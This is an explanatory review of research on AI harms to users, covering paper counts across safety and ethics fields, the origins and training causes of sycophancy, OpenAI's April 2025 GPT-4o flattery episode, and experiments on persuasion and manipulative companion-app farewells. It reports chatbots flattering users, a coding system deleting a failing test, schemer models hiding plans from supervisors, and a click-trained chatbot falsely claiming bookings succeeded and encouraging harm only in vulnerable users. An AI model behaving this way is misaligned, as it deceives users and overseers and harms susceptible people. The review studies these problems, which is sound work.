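Part of this follows from the definition, which usually classes work on social bias as ethics. Silva therefore also looked at how each abstract described the harm, regardless of the paper's class. Only 3 of the 254 described racial harm in the language of safety. Some of the others found that safety measures themselves caused the harm, which someone reading only safety papers could miss. Filters for toxic language, for example, worked badly for speakers of African American English.

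### How many papers study harm to users

Chalkidis and Søgaard searched for research on how AI affects its users' minds, including work on mental health, human thinking, addiction and deskilling (losing a skill by leaving the task to a machine). They found 10 such papers among the roughly 18,000 from 2025. Across all the years they searched, two papers dealt with addiction and none with deskilling.

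The survey also covered technical reports and other documents on seven families of models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, from 2022 to 2025. Companies discussed discrimination from the start and gave more attention to cyberattacks and weapons in the last two years, but said little about harm to users' thinking or mental health. A topic counted if a company discussed it, reported testing for it or stated an intention to address it, so the survey measures companies' attention to a harm, not how well they protect people from it.

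Ten papers is very few, but more teams may have studied the subject, because the search covered technical conferences, which mostly accept papers on new methods and models. A psychologist with three months of data on lonely users would be more likely to try a psychology journal or a conference on how people use computers. *Brainrot* describes several studies of deskilling, including one of doctors who perform colonoscopies, but its search found none at the technical conferences.

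Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection of 3,555 papers provides a rough check, because half of them come from the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES. One of the two researchers read the titles and abstracts and gave each paper up to three labels. Seventeen papers were labelled as covering emotional dependence on AI, 9 deskilling, and 5 psychosis or suicidal thoughts triggered by AI. Together these are at most 31 papers, or 0.9% of the collection, while 843 were labelled as covering bias in automated decisions. The 10 papers on these psychological effects and deskilling in *Brainrot* are about 0.5% of its safety papers. Both counts are rough, but they suggest that research on these effects makes up less than 1% of what the two fields publish.

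*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares generative AI papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with those from six leading American universities. The researchers collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025, used keywords and then a language model to identify 1,178 on safety and reliability, and sorted these into eight categories. The companies' safety papers were concentrated in alignment and in testing models, mostly before release.

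The counts of papers on particular risks come from searching the titles and abstracts of the full collection for groups of keywords. The table gives these counts, with shares calculated from the totals of 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers.

| Risk area | University papers | Company papers | Share of university papers | Share of company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 53 | 9 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
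| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Behavioural | 16 | 6 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Commercial | 16 | 5 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Disclosure | 15 | 7 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

These counts are weighted by author affiliation. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, it counts as half a paper for OpenAI. The 6 company papers on behavioural risks could therefore be six papers written entirely by company staff, or twelve where company staff were half the authors.

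"Behavioural" is also a mixed group. It includes any paper whose title or abstract contains a word such as "sycophancy", "persuasive", "addictive" or "reward-hacking". Reward hacking may have nothing to do with influencing people, as when a coding system deletes a failing test to get a perfect score. The list of words also leaves out "manipulation", "engagement" and "dependence". The count can therefore include papers that don't concern harm to users and miss others that do. The total of 22 doesn't show how many papers concern sycophancy, but Strauss and colleagues say that none covered addiction or the relationships people form with AI.

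The commercial group has similar problems. Its keywords are about advertising, marketing, hiring and recruiting, so a paper on software that ranks job applicants would count, but a paper on a chatbot that recommends its owner's product without disclosing the connection would count only if the abstract used one of those words. The count of 21 papers is better evidence of how often researchers mention these activities than of how often they study commercial harms.

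Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect the risks of products in use. The table supports this for medicine and misinformation, where universities devote two to three times as large a share of their papers to the subject as companies do, but not for behavioural risks, where the shares are almost the same. Both groups published so few papers that a difference of one or two would not be meaningful.

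The data also end a month before GPT-4o's flattery became public in April 2025. Research takes months to do and review, so most of the work the episode prompted would have appeared too late for this study, and probably too late for much of the 2025 conference data.

### Manipulation and sycophancy

Manipulation appears about eight times as often as sycophancy in a table in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's supplementary material. Someone who follows AI safety might expect sycophancy to be better studied, because it has an agreed place on lists of alignment problems and researchers can test for it easily.

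The table covers only 163 of the 3,555 papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field's positions and on how far it joined the two fields' concerns. They classed the 95.4% that scored below 3 on both as disengaged. The table shows the rest in three groups. Papers showing "compartmentalized coexistence" cover both fields' concerns without engaging with the disagreements, those showing "radical confrontation" argue against the other field, and those showing "critical bridging" try to connect the two.

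| Topic | Coexistence (72 papers) | Confrontation (32 papers) | Bridging (59 papers) | Approximate number of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 12% | 12% | 20% | 25 |
| Sycophancy | 1% | none | 3% | 3 |

The percentages are shares of each small group, and the last column converts them into numbers of papers. About 25 of the 163 papers dealt substantially with manipulation and 3 with sycophancy. This is evidence that manipulation comes up more often in papers about both fields, but it is almost no evidence of which topic has more papers overall.

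The selection probably favours papers on manipulation, because both fields are concerned with it. Safety researchers worry that a powerful system could manipulate its supervisors, and ethics researchers worry about companies that exploit their customers. There is no similar reason for a paper that measures how often a model agrees that the Earth is flat to discuss both fields, so it would most likely be among the 95.4% that the table omits.

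The labels are also uncertain. A language model read the 163 papers and decided which risks were central to each, and nobody compared its decisions with an independent reader's. The researchers did check the model's earlier scores, which were used to select the papers. Their agreement with the model was modest at first, and became substantial only after they had read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

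Their labels for the whole collection do not settle the matter either. Only 5 papers are labelled as sycophancy, and there is no label for manipulation. The count of 5 may well be too low, because each paper could have at most three labels and a study of sycophancy might have received other labels instead, such as reward hacking, which has 97 papers. The collection also ends in July 2025.

None of the five studies counts sycophancy and manipulation separately in the same set of papers. Doing so would require searching for both topics and reading the results, because "manipulation" in a computer science abstract often refers to a robot arm handling objects. These counts therefore can't show whether sycophancy is better studied than manipulation, as is commonly believed.

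### How few people connect the two fields

Research on topics such as manipulation often needs both someone who can test and retrain a model and someone who can run an experiment with volunteers or judge whether the influence was fair. Co-authorship shows how often such people work together.

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 conference papers. They filtered these by safety and ethics keywords and then with a language model, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They built a co-authorship network from the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field.

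They also tested whether this separation could have arisen by chance. They shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors many times, and separately rewired the connections while keeping each author's number of connections the same. Both kinds of random network were rarely as divided as the real one (p < 0.01). The separation is therefore one of the better-tested findings in these five studies.

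The links between the fields depend on a few people and papers. Five percent of papers supply more than 85% of the connections. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within one field rose to 85.8%, and when they removed 400, it reached 90.7%. If a few of those people took jobs at companies that publish little, or lost their grants, joint work could shrink noticeably.

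Co-authorship misses other kinds of contact, such as a safety researcher learning from ethics papers. The method also labels people by the keywords in their papers, so someone who changes vocabulary may appear to change field. The data lack the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences, in a year when safety research was growing quickly.

### Why coverage is uneven

The researchers suggest many reasons for the pattern, most of them conjectures. Chalkidis and Søgaard list five: companies have to obey existing laws, companies want products that will sell, some harms are easier to identify than others, researchers prefer problems where they can make quick progress, and universities follow companies' priorities. They say in a footnote that the list relies heavily on their own perception.

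Strauss and colleagues agree about commercial motives. They argue that companies have financial and legal reasons to avoid publishing research on harm from their own products, and that outsiders lack the deployment data to do that research themselves. They did not test this, but their figures allow a rough check. If commercial motives were the main cause, embarrassing subjects should make up a smaller share of companies' papers than of universities' papers.

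Companies publish relatively little on misinformation and medical uses, but accuracy makes up twice as large a share of their papers as it does of universities' papers. The greater focus on accuracy fits Chalkidis and Søgaard's suggestion that companies work on problems that make customers distrust a product. Companies and universities show no clear difference on behavioural risks.

But that last result does not rule out company influence. If universities copy companies' agendas, as Chalkidis and Søgaard suspect, both groups will neglect the same harms, and comparing them won't reveal the companies' influence. The shares could also be equal because behavioural harms are hard to study at both universities and companies.

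In a statistical test that allowed for topic, Strauss and colleagues found that company papers had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most cited 1%. This shows that other researchers pay attention to company papers, but not that they drop other subjects as a result.

The difficulty of measuring some harms is probably the most convincing of the proposed causes. A researcher can judge whether one reply contains violent content, but has to follow a person through many conversations to find out whether they are becoming dependent. Silva's finding that nearly all safety papers use automated measurements fits this explanation. So does the survey by Bo and colleagues, in which researchers named time and money as the main obstacles to studies with people. That survey is the most direct evidence, because its respondents are the people who make the choices.

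Even so, this explanation does not fit every count. Sycophancy is much easier to test than emotional dependence, so we would expect more papers on it, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's labels give 5 papers on sycophancy and 17 on emotional dependence. Their sycophancy count may be too low, and half of their collection comes from ethics conferences, where studies of people are more common. Anyone relying on this explanation would still need to account for the difference.

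Legal duties could explain why companies focus so much on discrimination and illegal content. They explain the focus on weapons and loss of control less well, because companies began publishing frontier safety frameworks in 2023, two years before the EU's code of practice.

Strauss and colleagues think that the field's origins in worries about human extinction led it to treat the model itself as the source of danger and to overlook how companies sell and use it. But if only 1.3% of safety papers deal directly with catastrophic risks, as Silva's count suggests, those papers can hardly be taking much conference space from other subjects. The explanation is more plausible if fear of catastrophe also motivates much of the work on interpretability and alignment, but neither study measured researchers' motives.

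Silva offers a deeper historical explanation, drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter. In this view, the safety field's idea of "humanity" leaves out Black people, so the field treats harm to them as bias rather than catastrophe. Silva made three predictions from this view and said in advance which results would count against them. The results supported all three predictions, which were that research on racial harm would appear in different places from safety work, that safety papers would depend on measurements of models, and that authors would describe racial harm as bias.

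This is more demanding than listing likely causes after the fact. But the expectations concern where papers appear and what they contain, so the results fit other explanations too. For example, researchers may send work on race to ethics conferences because the reviewers there know the subject. Roytburg and Miller suggest that disputes over priorities and practicality keep safety and ethics researchers apart, but their tests show only that the two groups are separate, not that these disputes are the reason.

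A change that affected one harm but not another would be a better test. In July 2025, the EU's code of practice listed harmful manipulation as a systemic risk but did not list emotional dependence. If legal duties influence research, papers on manipulation should increase faster than those on dependence from 2026 onwards, first at the companies that signed the code and later at universities. If it matters more that these harms are hard to measure, papers on both should stay scarce until someone finds a cheaper way to study people over time.

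## Sycophancy: how it became a standard alignment topic

Published counts do not establish how much research there is on sycophancy, but it has been an established topic in alignment research for years. Alignment researchers worried about approval-seeking before they had good measurements of it, and it then turned out to be easy to measure.

### A worry about approval

In a 2021 essay, Cotra imagined an eight-year-old who inherits a $1 trillion company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can judge candidates only by watching them in a trial. Three kinds of candidate can pass: saints, who really want to help; sycophants, who do whatever pleases the child in the short term; and schemers, who behave well until they have the job and then pursue their own plans.

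Developers face a similar problem when they reward a model for behaviour that looks good to them. In one of Cotra's examples, a financial adviser model earns approval when its customers make money, so it puts them into Ponzi schemes that appear to pay well. If people discover the fraud and punish the model, it might become honest or get better at hiding fraud, and its developers might be unable to tell which. Alignment researchers care about a chatbot that praises a bad houseplant business because it could be an early, mild case of a system that wins approval by misleading its supervisors.

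### The first measurements

Perez and colleagues tested for sycophancy in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). In each prompt, a user described their background and beliefs, then asked a question about politics, philosophy or language technology that had two possible answers. The models tended to pick the answer that matched the user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites this study among the evidence that larger models tend to be more sycophantic, which suggested the problem might get worse as models improved.

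These prompts were artificial, because few people describe their political history before asking a question. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more realistic tasks. All five gave more positive feedback on a poem or argument when the user said they liked it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Suggesting a wrong answer, even with the words "but I'm really not sure", lowered accuracy by up to 27%.

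The researchers then looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of responses that Anthropic had used in training. For each pair, a person had chosen the better response. GPT-4 labelled the pairs for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. People favoured truthful responses, and matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of what they chose. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%.

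### How rewarding approval produces agreement

Training can magnify even a preference that weak. Shapira and colleagues describe the process in two stages. Developers first train a reward model to give higher scores to the responses people tend to choose. They then use those scores as the reward signal for training the chatbot.

Suppose that people compare two replies to the houseplant plan, one that accepts the forecast and one that corrects it, and choose the agreeable reply 60% of the time. Under the standard formula (the Bradley–Terry model), the chance that one reply beats another depends only on the gap between their scores:

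P(agreement wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−gap)

A 60% chance corresponds to a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In the second stage, the ideal result of training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β × score) and rescales the total to 100%. The number β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. Each unit of β therefore multiplies the odds of agreement by e^0.41, or 1.5. If the chatbot agreed 30% of the time before training, the results are as follows:

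| Training pressure (β) | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Replies that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 49% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 76% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 96% |

People who chose the agreeable reply only slightly more often than the correction would end up with a chatbot that almost always agreed.

The process magnifies good preferences too. If people had chosen the correction 60% of the time, a pressure of 5 would have cut agreement to 5%. The process can only magnify behaviour the model already shows, so a model that never agreed with false claims before this stage would not start agreeing with them. Real replies vary more than in this example, and under strong pressure a few sycophantic replies with extremely high scores can outweigh a general preference for corrections.

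Subtracting 0.41 from the score of every agreeable reply would hold agreement at 30%, however strongly the model was trained to maximise the score. Shapira and colleagues derive a general version of this penalty, which prevents training from making the model more sycophantic but does not remove existing sycophancy.

### How much comes from earlier training

Much of a model's sycophancy may arise before preference training. Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and that only some forms of sycophancy increased afterwards. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, running three sycophancy tests on three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. After learning from example responses, but before any preference training, the models already scored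 at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that every model they tested deferred to claims in the prompt, even before its developers had trained it to be an assistant. The tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent at that point and appeared later. This seems to conflict with the results of Yang and colleagues, whose models without assistant training gave up correct answers under pressure 59% to 78% of the time. The difference may come from the tests, because Yang and colleagues' objections became more elaborate and eventually included citations. A model could have been deferring to these new claims rather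 than to the objection itself.

The preference data also look less one-sided than they once did. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets and found that the responses people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

Preference training therefore seems to amplify sycophancy more than it creates it, at least in small open models. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training text may be more to blame than users' tastes. That conclusion may not apply to large commercial chatbots, whose developers can add reward signals that the open models never had.

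### What went wrong with GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT is the best-known example. It combined the signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks with fresher data and a change in how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but together they produced a chatbot that flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them into impulsive decisions. In one case, which *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits to Bloomberg, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

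OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before launch:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like it |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | Mostly covered direct harm by malicious users |
| Experts talking to the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
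| Test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. When the good figures conflicted with the experts' unease, managers went with the figures. The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it partly measured whether people liked the replies, and a flattering model is good at producing replies people like.

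The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI afterwards promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trials looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process and planned trials with volunteers. It also said that its safety work would give more attention to people's use of ChatGPT for personal advice, which had not been a primary focus. These changes came soon after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework.

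The episode is good evidence that a company can make a chatbot more sycophantic by accident and that ordinary checks can miss it. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the click signal while keeping the other changes.

### From model tests to effects on people

None of this shows that sycophancy harms anyone. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how it affects people's behaviour towards each other. They first gave 11 models more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer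 in 51% of them. The Decoder describes one post whose writer had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors should take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how people who received sycophantic replies differed from the others.

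| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Neither a friendlier tone nor the label significantly changed these two outcomes. People who got critical replies also apologised or admitted fault more often in letters to the other person (75% against 50%).

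In the study's first and third experiments, participants who received sycophantic replies rated themselves 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. "Dependence" is a strong word for this, because the researchers did not track whether participants did use it again.

The experiment also compared only a chatbot that approved with one that disapproved. According to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the live chat used one chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and another instructed to treat them as "morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore cannot show whether an ordinary chatbot leaves people worse off than no chatbot.

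*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included that missing comparison. Its 1,500 participants made decisions about investing, sharing money, supporting public policies and other matters. They first stated which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But talking to it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made their answers more accurate where a correct answer existed. Of 249 experts asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

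A likely explanation is that even a flattering adviser mentions some facts people had overlooked, and users discount the flattery. The houseplant entrepreneur might hear five arguments for the business and three against, and still learn from the three. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, the benefit almost disappeared, though people did not end up further apart than those who decided alone.

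The two studies conflict less than they seem to, since both found that more sycophancy moves people towards what they already thought. They used different comparisons and covered different subjects. The subject may matter because someone may find it easier to discount flattery about an investment than about a quarrel with a sister. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could do more harm in such quarrels.

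### Sycophancy in current models

Models released in 2026 are still sycophantic. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them in long conversations, using a measure designed not to count ordinary kindness as a failure. Failure rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and five of the eight failed about half the time or more.

An instruction to prioritise accuracy lowered the sycophancy rate from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra and from 64.4% to 7.4% for Gemini. But it also made the models colder or more paternalistic when support was appropriate. The rate of this opposite failure rose from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6 Astra and from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini.

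Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024. The results do not support the early fear that sycophancy would keep growing as models improved, but they also show no sign of a decline.

Such tests may not match what users see. Researchers usually test a model through the company's programming interface, while most people use the app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared the two for four leading chatbots on the same 1,000 prompts and found that sycophancy differed between them.

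### Why researchers could take it up easily

In the basic sycophancy experiment, a researcher asks a model a question neutrally, asks it again with the user's opinion added, and counts how often the answer changes. Another model can grade thousands of replies, so a doctoral student could run such a study in a few days without recruiting participants. The result would be a score, which technical conferences are used to.

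Researchers can also study sycophancy without usage records. Yang and colleagues used open models, and Cheng and colleagues used Reddit posts. Studying its causes in a commercial model is harder. Sharma and colleagues could examine the reward model behind Claude 2 and follow sycophancy through its training because most of them worked at Anthropic.

Even experiments with people can be cheap if the effect appears within one conversation. Cheng and colleagues paid $2.50 to each participant who read about an imagined conflict and $4 to each who took part in the live chat. That comes to about $5,200 for the 1,604 people in those two experiments, before fees and payments to people they screened out. Following users for months would cost far more, and researchers studying sycophancy have mostly avoided it.

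Existing theory gave the work a purpose that safety funders recognised. Sharma and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy for computing funds, and MATS, a research training programme, funded one of the lead researchers for part of the project. One paper's acknowledgements are weak evidence about funding in general, but they are consistent with Open Philanthropy's later call for proposals, which covered systems that trick human raters but not engagement optimisation.

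The same paper connects sycophancy to deceiving overseers. The researchers wrote responses to 266 common misconceptions, some correcting the user and others agreeing persuasively. They asked people to choose between the responses without looking anything up, much as a supervisor might have to judge work beyond their expertise. People usually preferred the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. On the hardest ones, Claude 2's reward model scored the sycophantic response above a helpful correction 45% of the time. If neither people nor reward models can reliably spot convincing falsehoods, training on their judgements could teach a model to produce more of them.

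That is a good reason for alignment researchers to study sycophancy, but it does not make every sycophancy study relevant to loss of control. A chatbot can give in when someone asks "Are you sure?" without planning to deceive anyone. These experiments also do not show whether a model that stops flattering users becomes more honest with its developers.

### Whether companies will fix it anyway

Outside money might do more good elsewhere if companies will reduce sycophancy for their own reasons, and there is some reason to think they will. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days, Anthropic's own staff did much of the early research, and customers who lose money on a bad plan may blame the chatbot that praised it.

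Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces will be enough to reduce sycophancy, because their participants trusted the sycophantic replies more and rated them 9% to 15% higher in quality. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, however, people liked the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less than the ordinary one. They rated it 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again.

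Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, help to reconcile these results. They created four versions of one model by giving it no instructions or telling it to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. About 200 people discussed policies with one of the four versions, and another 198 used one to improve their emails. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, although it had also been told to be polite. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the one without instructions.

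In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pushed each version towards wrong answers. The objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

Users therefore seem to penalise companies for making a chatbot less sycophantic than usual without rewarding them for making it more so. If that is right, companies will probably correct an excess like GPT-4o's without outside pressure and leave the ordinary level alone. The lack of any trend across 102 models since 2024 fits this well. Commercial pressure is not the only influence, since GPT-6 Astra is popular even though it failed less than half as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash in *FIGS*. But a company that used user ratings to choose between Naveed and Fain's versions would pick the ordinary one over the objective one, and its customers would get more wrong answers when they argued with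 the chatbot.

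## Manipulation, engagement and commercial harms: the evidence and the obstacles

Researchers can test for sycophancy with little more than a chatbot and an answer key. Manipulation, engagement optimisation and commercial steering are harder to test this way because the effects on users have to be measured. Several recent studies have done this with volunteers, and some cost no more than a sycophancy experiment. Researchers know much less about how the effects build up over months, how often they occur in ordinary use, and whether companies intend them.

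### Training that singles out vulnerable users

The preference training that amplifies agreement can also teach a chatbot to manipulate. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) began with a small open model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, and the researchers retrained it on those users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's GPT-4o update used a similar signal about five months later.

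In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but its booking tool always failed. Within a few rounds it learned to say the booking had gone through. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and it learned to encourage them.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable". These users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their profiles hinted that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The other users rewarded sensible advice. The chatbot learned to tell the two groups apart and encouraged harmful behaviour only in the 2%.

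Manipulation this narrowly targeted is easy to miss. Suppose a chatbot with a billion users manipulates 90% of its susceptible users and nobody else, which comes to 1.8% of all users, or 18 million people. An auditor who read conversations from 100 random users would have about a one-in-six chance of finding no manipulation.

Standard sycophancy tests missed it too. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same on them after training as before, so a company that tests for sycophancy before launch can't assume it would also catch manipulation. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit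 New York in such weather.

These simulations show that training on clicks can produce targeted manipulation if some users reward it. They don't show how many real users would, because the researchers decided what the simulated users liked. Williams and colleagues considered a trial with real people too expensive and ethically difficult, but they cite a lower-stakes study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead the raters.

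### How far one conversation moves people

The largest persuasion experiments used real people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults to discuss political issues with one of 19 models, which they told to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

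Talking to GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. The team also compared ways of making models more persuasive:

| Change | Extra effect on opinions (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| A later version of GPT-4o, with different training after the initial stage | +3.50 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | +2.32 |
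| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | +1.59 |
| Giving the model information about the user | +0.43 |

Personal information had little effect on how persuasive the models were, although people often worry about it. Factual claims had more effect, but the models became less accurate when they used more of them. When the later GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims seem to have been a by-product, since telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

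This complicates the link with manipulation, because the experiments measure the combined effect of accurate facts, which help people to reason, and confident false claims, which mislead them.

They also measure opinions, which may be a poor guide to actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to talk to a chatbot and then gave them the chance to sign a real petition with their name and email address. In two studies, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

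The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions of the conversation in the first study, and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few versions, the true correlation could still be moderate (from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first study). The second study offers stronger evidence, because its fact-heavy approach was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of the eight at getting signatures.

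Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. Similarly, the houseplant entrepreneur already wants to start the business, and the manipulative reply pushes them to sign the lease. A study that only asked whether they still liked the plan could miss the effect entirely.

Random assignment leaves little doubt that the conversations caused these changes. But the researchers told the models to persuade and paid people to take part, and signing a petition takes little effort. The results show that chatbots can influence people when instructed to, but they don't show how often commercial chatbots push users without such instructions.

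### Replies to a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or partners. Many earn money from subscriptions, paid extras or advertising, so they benefit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these chatbots write when a user tries to leave.

Researchers tested six popular AI companion apps 200 times each. In each test, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a prewritten goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was manipulative, for instance because it made the user feel guilty or ignored the goodbye. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for well-being, produced no manipulative replies.

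No real users took part in the audit, despite the phrase "real farewells" in the paper's summary, so the audit can't show how often people get such replies. In conversations from three chatbots, one of them Flourish, users said goodbye 11.5% to 23.2% of the time. If users of the other five apps did the same, they would get a manipulative reply in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations. The share would be higher for the most engaged users, who say goodbye more often.

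The team then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and got one of six replies at random. After a polite farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. This tactic, the same one as in the cliffhanger about the business plan, worked better than guilt or pretending to grab the user's arm.

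The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, is so large partly because people in the control group wrote almost nothing. The most effective tactic kept people in the conversation for less than an extra minute and a half. They seem to have stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and three-quarters of the users in them had repeated that they wanted to leave.

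The experiment is good evidence that such replies delay people from leaving, but it covers only a single goodbye. Over several weeks, the tactics might create a habit or drive users away. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others, especially when the language was needy or coercive. Companies therefore have a reason to remove needy or coercive lines, but less reason to drop cliffhangers.

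### A month with a chatbot

In a longer study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

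The differences between these groups were small. On a dependence scale from 1 to 5, people using the expressive voice finished 0.11 points below people using text. Those who had personal conversations finished slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics (0.03 points on a scale from 1 to 4), but slightly less dependent. The researchers adjusted these figures for time spent chatting. Because the expressive voice led people to chat for longer (6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text), the adjustment could hide part of its effect.

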